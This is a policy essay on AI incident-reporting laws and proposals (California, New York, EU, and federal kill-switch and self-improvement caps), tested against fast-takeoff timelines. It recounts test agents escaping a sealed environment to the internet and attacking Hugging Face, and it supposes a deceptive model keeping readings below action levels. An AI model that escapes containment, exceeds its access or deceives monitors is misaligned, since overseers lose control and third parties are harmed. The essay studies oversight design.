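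Rules are easier to write for a reactor than for an AI model, because engineers know what coolant temperature is dangerous, whereas no instrument measures "materially increased catastrophic risk". But some events inside an AI company are as clear as a temperature reading, such as a model connecting to the internet from an environment that is supposed to be sealed, an agent gaining administrator rights that nobody gave it, or copies of the weights leaving secure storage. A regulator and the developers could agree on a list of such events in advance, with a class and a response for each.

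On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the hacking test could go on. If the company had agreed on an action level for unauthorized use of internal systems, they would have had to declare an incident whether or not they found it worrying. OpenAI's new thirty-minute targets for notifying staff and pausing a suspicious activity are close to the nuclear timetable, but they don't cover telling anyone outside the company.

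The comparison with reactors fails in two ways. Unlike a reactor, a deceptive model might deliberately keep every reading below the action level. Also, the physics of a reactor doesn't change, but in a fast takeoff the list of action levels would go out of date, because each new generation of models may fail in ways that nobody has written a level for.

### Power to act on a report

Newsom started California's reform with an executive order in September 2026. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revived the idea of a kill switch, which was part of the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier. The state's Government Operations Agency took advice from four outside experts and consulted Cal OES, and the state published the resulting recommendations on November 18.

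Besides shortening the reporting window, the state's proposals would expand the range of incidents that companies report and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, whom SB 53 leaves out. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a story first published by CalMatters, developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This disclosure would cover the feedback loop itself and would be required even if no incident had occurred.

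The new powers are of two kinds, and they suit different situations.

**Emergency shutdown.** Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut a model down, and the state could order them to do it. Lost Coast Outpost says this power is for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Newsweek adds that the state is considering several layers of intervention instead of a simple on-off switch. A shutdown order would have been little use against the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI began stopping the test on the day of the alert. It would matter if a company wanted to keep a dangerous model running because the model was valuable, which is most likely during a takeoff.

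**A cap on recursive self-improvement.** Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is when AI systems design their own more capable successors. The Governor of California defines it as a model doing this "without human input". A law that used that phrase literally would exclude nearly everything companies do today. Of California's proposed powers, only a cap clearly fits a capability jump with no accident, because in that case the company has no emergency to shut down.

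Members of Congress have similar proposals. In July, Representative Ted Lieu and a Republican co-sponsor introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, 2026, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*). Being able to slow a model down may be more useful than being able to stop it, because officials would be reluctant to order a complete shutdown based on a doubtful report. In September, Representative Ro Khanna planned a stricter bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*).

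### Progress by early December

California's new legislative session opened on December 7. On that day Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Bonta as a sponsor. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes its main parts:

- The largest developers could devote only a limited share of their computing power to recursive self-improvement.
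- They would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others.
- They would publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, showing how much computing power goes to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports.
- Cal OES would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter and adjust them.

Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, without naming them. A package of bills introduced the same day would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

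Monthly reports would be three times as frequent as SB 53's default summaries, and the evaluators would give officials a way to check them. However, the cap limits only the share of computing power that goes into research, and better software lets each unit of computing power do more. If software efficiency doubled four times between two quarterly reviews, the same share would support sixteen times as much work. Cal OES would have to keep lowering the cap to hold the pace steady, and would need people who could calculate by how much.

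| Proposal | What it would change | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (federal) | Trigger: internal models that can speed up AI research | Introduced in June |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Window: 72 hours, plus periodic reports on internal use | Introduced in July |
| AI Kill Switch Act (federal) | Power: developers must be able to throttle or stop a system | Introduced in July |
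| Human Control Over AI Act (federal) | Power: ban on self-improving AI until safeguards exist | Planned in September |
| California's recommendations | Trigger, window (48 hours) and power | Published November 18 |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (California) | Monthly reports, cap and waiting period | Introduced December 7 |

None of the proposals is close to taking effect. Federal bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. In California, Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with the Legislature after taking office in January. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028, though lawmakers can make an urgent bill effective at once with a two-thirds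 vote. Without that vote, the new powers would arrive after the year in which several forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher.

### Objections from industry

Companies' first public reactions to the California plan were fairly mild. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the recommendations advanced the discussion of topics like independent evaluation. By August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, was asking California to toughen it. Large developers may prefer one strict rule for everyone over the lawsuits and subpoenas that followed the break-ins.

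In 2025, trade associations objected that SB 53 had vague triggers and inflexible timing. Those objections are stronger now, because "materially accelerate" is a much vaguer trigger than a death or an injury, and forty-eight hours is far less time than fifteen days. A staged report would resolve most of the timing problem. An agreed list of easily identified events would resolve the vagueness for accidents, but probably not for research speed.

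A cap raises a bigger objection because a company could lose its lead. IFP warns that rules binding only American developers might put them at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, and says new policies shouldn't systematically penalize the more cautious companies and countries. It also warns against creating regulatory powers that someone could misuse. A state office that set the permitted pace of research at five companies every three months would have great influence over which of them wins, and the companies would have strong reasons to lobby it.

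IFP instead proposes preparing without yet restricting anything. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would work out which kinds of automated research are too risky and what companies should do when they cross a threshold, such as moving researchers and chips to safety work or to products. Because officials and companies would agree on the response beforehand, this resembles the nuclear system of action levels more than an incident law.

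### Waiting before a model is used

All these reporting rules apply after something has happened. A waiting period starts earlier, when the developer finishes a new model. The developer then delays using the model for a certain purpose, so that problems can come to light before it has helped build the next one.

Anthropic adopted such a wait on November 30, 2026, as an experiment. It will wait fourteen days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of sixty to ninety days, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei also delayed the initial training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks.

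The effect depends on how often a company finishes new models. If it finishes one every eight weeks, a fourteen-day wait lets each model work on research for six weeks before a better one exists. With a sixty-day wait, each model would start research four days after its successor was finished, so the company would always be using its second-best model. Every improvement would take an extra two months to feed back into the loop. The longer wait would slow a fast takeoff a good deal but hardly affect a company that releases one model a year.

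A 14-day wait before a model starts doing research at Anthropic gives the company's safety staff time to test it. The wait helps a government official only if the company also sends a notice on the first day and the official has the power to extend the wait. With both, the timing would be far better than under any present law, because the official would hear about the model before it began research. By the time a company files a report on the fifteenth day after discovering an incident, the model may have been doing research for months.

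The rule also needs definitions that companies could contest. Developers keep training their models after the first version is ready, and it isn't obvious which later version counts as new. A company that never declared a model finished might never have to wait. The definitions would also have to separate capabilities research from safety research, which often uses the same experiments, and from ordinary programming, which speeds up both. Checking any of this would require access to a company's internal records, which outside evaluators have had only on terms the companies set.

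A voluntary wait is also easier to abandon than a legally required one. Anthropic loses two weeks per model to any competitor that doesn't wait, and that loss grows as research speeds up, because more progress happens in two weeks. The fourteen days will therefore be hardest to keep when research is fastest, which is also when they would be most useful. This is a good argument for Amodei's view that the law should require the wait.

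## The deadlines set against takeoffs of a year, four months and four weeks

The calculations below multiply each reporting window by the average speed-up to convert it into days of ordinary progress. Each takeoff contains three years of ordinary progress, so the average speed-up is 3 if the takeoff lasts a year, 9 if it lasts four months and 39 if it lasts four weeks. The first two cases come from Forethought's simulation, which also has a more extreme case of ten years of progress in four months, a speed-up of 30.

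Forethought doesn't estimate the chance of a four-week takeoff, and its model would produce one only with extreme settings. Three years of overall progress requires 24 doublings of software. At the top of Forethought's range, software starts out improving 32 times as fast as before, and 24 doublings at that pace would take 68 days. The pace would have to keep rising steeply for them to fit into 28 days.

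| Window | Speed-up of 3 (a year) | Speed-up of 9 (four months) | Speed-up of 30 (four months) | Speed-up of 39 (four weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 3 days | 9 days | 30 days | 39 days |
| 72 hours | 9 days | 27 days | 90 days | 117 days |
| 5 days | 15 days | 45 days | 150 days | 195 days |
| 15 days | 45 days | 135 days | 450 days | 585 days |

Forethought estimates that the effective compute used to develop AI has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, the 135 days of progress that fit into California's window at a speed-up of 9 would multiply effective compute by about 2.3, and the 450 days at a speed-up of 30 would multiply it by about 17. The report might describe a model that the company was about to replace if the speed-up were 9, and one that it had probably replaced already, perhaps more than once, if the speed-up were 30.

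These speed-ups are averages, and the pace would change during the takeoff. Suppose the speed-up in a four-month takeoff starts at 4 (Forethought's median starting point, converted from software to AI progress as a whole) and rises by the same percentage every day until it reaches 17. The average is still 9, but the first fifteen days contain about 66 days of ordinary progress and the last fifteen contain about 233. A company that discovered an incident near the end could therefore make three and a half times as much progress before reporting it as one that discovered an incident at the start.

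Companies can report before the deadline. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in one day after finding the link. At a speed-up of 9, a one-day delay allows nine days' worth of progress at the normal pace, compared with 135 for a 15-day delay. Other companies might be as quick, though one that expected officials to slow it down would have less reason to hurry.

### The July break-in replayed

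The table shows each law's reporting window as if every law had covered the Hugging Face break-in and New York's and Illinois's had already taken effect. OpenAI says that agents first compromised Hugging Face's systems on July 11 and that it linked the attack to its own tests on July 20. Each window starts on the later date.

| Rule | Last day to report | Days since first compromise | Share of a year | Share of four months | Share of four weeks | Detection lag as a share of the total |
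|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | August 4 | 24 | 7% | 20% | 86% | 38% |
| EU Code, 5 days | July 25 | 14 | 4% | 12% | 50% | 64% |
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | July 23 | 12 | 3% | 10% | 43% | 75% |
| Emergency rule, 24 hours | July 21 | 10 | 3% | 8% | 36% | 90% |

Every total includes the nine days that passed before OpenAI found the link, and no reporting deadline shortens that detection lag. Nine days is almost a third of a four-week takeoff, and at a speed-up of 9 it amounts to 81 days of progress.

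Lawmakers could start the fifteen-day window at the incident itself, so that the time a developer takes to notice it counts toward the deadline. Fifteen days from July 11 would have ended on July 26, nine days before the August deadline. But a company that took more than fifteen days to notice an incident would already have broken the law, which would give it a reason not to report it.

Reports from victims might do more to shorten the lag. Hugging Face could have reported the attack through Cal OES's public channel on July 16, the day it announced the attack. That was four days before OpenAI knew it was responsible and nineteen days before OpenAI's report would have been due. The state would have learned that an AI agent had attacked a company, but probably not whose agent it was.

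July 11 is also a late date to count from. Agents in OpenAI's test environment had reached the internet by May 26, and if the incident began then, August 4 was its seventieth day. Seventy days is 58% of a four-month takeoff.

None of the four rules would have produced a report before the attack ended on July 13, so a report would mainly have helped officials check the cleanup. By July 23, staff had reported that everything running on the research model and its relatives was shut down. They later found another copy from the same family still in light use, and shut it down on July 29. If an official had read a report on July 23 and asked whether every copy was off, staff would have said yes in good faith and been wrong. By California's deadline of August 4, every known copy had been shut down.

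### Summaries during a takeoff

Incident reports are only one source of information for the state, which also receives the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk.

If a four-month takeoff began the day after a summary, the next summary would be due about 91 days later. At a speed-up of 9, the company would by then have made 2.2 years of progress, out of three for the whole takeoff. A second summary would fall within the four months only if the takeoff began within about a month before a summary was due. A four-week takeoff would have about a 31% chance of including a summary, assuming it was equally likely to start on any day of the quarter. A year-long takeoff would include four summaries, which is enough to show a trend if they mention the pace of research.

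California's yearly public summary is slower still. If a four-month takeoff began on January 2, 2027, it would end in early May, and the next summary would be due eight months later. Even during a year-long takeoff, only one summary would come due.

The law also limits the sharing of quarterly summaries. The text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, lets Cal OES and the Attorney General forward incident reports and reports from covered employees, but it doesn't mention forwarding the summaries. An official who learned from a summary that a company's research was running at five times the ordinary pace would have no explicit permission to tell the federal government. Arnold and Llerena find this restriction confusing, because they expect assessments of internal use to be among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security.

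### How long officials took

Officials need time to understand a report and decide what to do. The public response to the Hugging Face break-in gives a rough idea of how much, although no official was acting on a mandatory report. The last column converts each delay into AI progress, assuming a speed-up of 9.

| Date in 2026 | Official response | Days after OpenAI's disclosure | Progress at a speed-up of 9 |
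|---|---|---|---|
| August 3 | Fifteen states demand transparency from OpenAI | 13 | 4 months |
| August 10 | Cal OES tells a hearing that the break-in was not reportable | 20 | 6 months |
| September 30 | California serves a subpoena | 71 | 1.8 years |
| October 14 | The AI Office's requests for information become public | 85 | 2.1 years |
| November 16 | California sues | 118 | 2.9 years |

If a four-month takeoff had begun on July 21, the day of OpenAI's disclosure, it would have ended on November 18, two days after the state filed its suit and before the court had ruled on anything.

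The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the attack was over and investigators had little reason to rush. Officials facing a live danger would presumably start with a phone call, not a lawsuit to assign responsibility. OpenAI may also have slowed the investigators down, since California accuses it of withholding information. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organizations affected (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

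More investigators did not obviously make the process faster. The California Department of Justice subpoenaed OpenAI around the time the press reported that the Federal Trade Commission would probably escalate its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

In the hypothetical case of the falsified logs, officials worked much faster, taking ten days to understand the report and eleven more to get the model restricted. The full delay from the first harm to a response is those 21 days plus the July detection lag.

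| Window | Detection lag | Officials | Total | Share of four months | Share of four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 9 days | 21 days | 45 days | 38% | More than all of it |
| 72 hours | 9 days | 21 days | 33 days | 28% | More than all of it |
| 24 hours | 9 days | 21 days | 31 days | 26% | More than all of it |

### The view that the windows are too long

The New York State Senate's press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the state's shorter deadline as an improvement on California's, listing reporting within 72 hours "as opposed to 15 days" among the act's key additional protections.

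In a fast takeoff, those twelve days bring as much progress as 36 ordinary days at a speed-up of 3, 108 at 9 and 360 at 30. The twelve days matter most when the company already understands the danger and the model is still running, because then officials are waiting only for the report.

Further cuts gain much less. Going from 72 hours to 24 hours saves two days, or 18 days of progress at a speed-up of 9. In the July replay, the shorter windows leave detection lag as most of the delay, and halving that lag would then save more than abolishing the reporting window altogether. (Half of nine days is four and a half, and the whole window in New York is three.)

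Shortening the window also wouldn't reduce the 21 days that officials take in the example, and it wouldn't help with an event that no law covers. In a four-week takeoff, cutting the deadline from fifteen days to one would bring the response sooner, but still too late.

### The view that the trigger matters more

Arnold and Llerena care more about widening the trigger for reporting than about speeding up most reports. The replay is a good argument for their priorities, because it needed an assumption to produce any dates. Under the real law no report was due, so even a one-hour deadline would have made no difference.

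Requiring reports on more kinds of incidents could also have given more warning than any change to the deadline. If the law had covered agents escaping to the internet, a report on the first escape would have been due on June 10, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, even under California's fifteen-day deadline. A 24-hour deadline applied to the attack would have produced a report on July 21, eight days after the attack ended.

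| | Trigger covers only the attack | Trigger covers the first escape to the internet |
|---|---|---|
| 15-day window | August 4 | June 10 |
| 24-hour window | July 21 | May 27 |

The right-hand column assumes that an internal team's observation on about May 26 counted as the company's discovery, which its lawyers might dispute.

This works because an early, minor event came 46 days before the serious one, and the law could catch it. A takeoff at a speed-up of 39 would fit 46 days of ordinary progress into little more than one day. If incidents grew more serious in step with capabilities, a report due fifteen days after the minor event would arrive long after the major one. In a very fast takeoff, a law that covers minor events therefore also needs a short reporting deadline.

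The number of notices is also a problem, since the one about the escape in May might have been one of more than 80 from OpenAI alone. A broader reporting requirement for accidents would still not cover a jump in research ability that involved no accident.

### The view that takeoff will be slow enough

The replayed 24 days would be 7% of a takeoff that lasted a year and about 2% of one that lasted three years. Anyone who shares Erdil and Barnett's doubts that software improvements can sustain themselves for long could reasonably conclude that a fifteen-day deadline is fine and that the real weaknesses are elsewhere.

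Today's pace fits this view. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times the ordinary rate. At that rate, it would make about a month of ordinary progress within California's fifteen-day deadline and about six and a half weeks of it in the 24 days of the replay. A report on the July break-in would have described models that were still close to the frontier.

A fast takeoff might begin slowly. Forethought points out that if fully automated research made software improve 30 times as fast, earlier systems might already have made it improve 10 times as fast and used up some of the easier gains. It therefore tested a version of its model in which AI takes over research gradually, and still found that three years of progress would probably happen in one. A reporting law has the best chance of working during that gradual lead-up, because officials could learn of incidents while the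 models involved still resembled the newest ones. The July break-in may turn out to have been one of those incidents.

SB 53 seems to have been written to produce evidence for better rules later. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Bateman, Ziosi and colleagues, explains the law this way and describes the dilemma lawmakers face, in which acting too early risks entrenching bad policy and acting too late leaves people exposed.

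However, early reports can lead to better rules only if the lead-up lasts longer than the legislative process or lawmakers use urgent procedures. California's reforms would ordinarily take effect in January 2028 at the earliest, more than seventeen months after the break-in became public. A six-month lead-up could still give a company time to fix its own test environment.

Relying on a slow takeoff is also a large risk. Forethought gives about a 40% chance that full automation would compress at least three years of progress into four months, which is far too little time to update a law. That estimate might be too high or too low, but a state that relied on a slow takeoff would have no faster rule in place if the takeoff turned out to be fast.

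A slow takeoff also doesn't guarantee timely reports. OpenAI discovered two of its "critical" incidents only months after they happened. If a developer took 90 days to detect an incident and then used a full fifteen-day reporting window, the report would arrive 105 days after the incident, a delay equal to 29% of a year-long takeoff. A slow takeoff with no qualifying incident would produce no incident reports.

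### The view that reports need power behind them

Arnold and Llerena write that "information is only as valuable as the actions it informs." They warn that if reports stay with a state agency that has limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit.

California fits that description, because Cal OES could only ask a company to stop a running model. The Attorney General could go to court, but the steps leading to the November lawsuit took almost as long as a four-month takeoff.

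Europe's example shows that having enforcement powers isn't enough to keep up with a fast takeoff. A report filed on July 25, the last day allowed by the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, would have reached the AI Office eight days before its enforcement powers began. Even after they began, its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic became public only in October. Two successive four-week takeoffs could have started and finished between the day the powers began and October.

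Reports can be useful even when the recipient has no enforcement powers. Other companies' disclosures, state investigations and California's reforms all followed OpenAI's voluntary disclosure in July. A company that has to describe an incident to outsiders may take it more seriously. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that the hacking test could continue. They might have decided differently if they had been required to explain the decision to a state official within three days. Some recipients can also act without legal power over the developer, for example by warning other companies about a software flaw.

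Arnold and Llerena suggest sending information to whoever is best placed to use it. They expect the federal government to lead on national security, and note that the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries outside the EU under suitable agreements. But each transfer adds delay. A report that spent two days at Cal OES, three in Washington and two at an allied government would be delayed by a week, which is 63 days of progress at a speed-up of 9.

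Agreeing on the response in advance removes much more of the delay. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the state's first AI safety bill, told Mission Local that people in national security plan ahead instead of waiting for an attack to decide what to do. If a company noticed an incident within a day and reported it the next, and an official restricted the model on the third day under a plan both had already accepted, the process would take 11% of a four-week takeoff. An extra week of argument about whether the plan applied would raise that to 36%.
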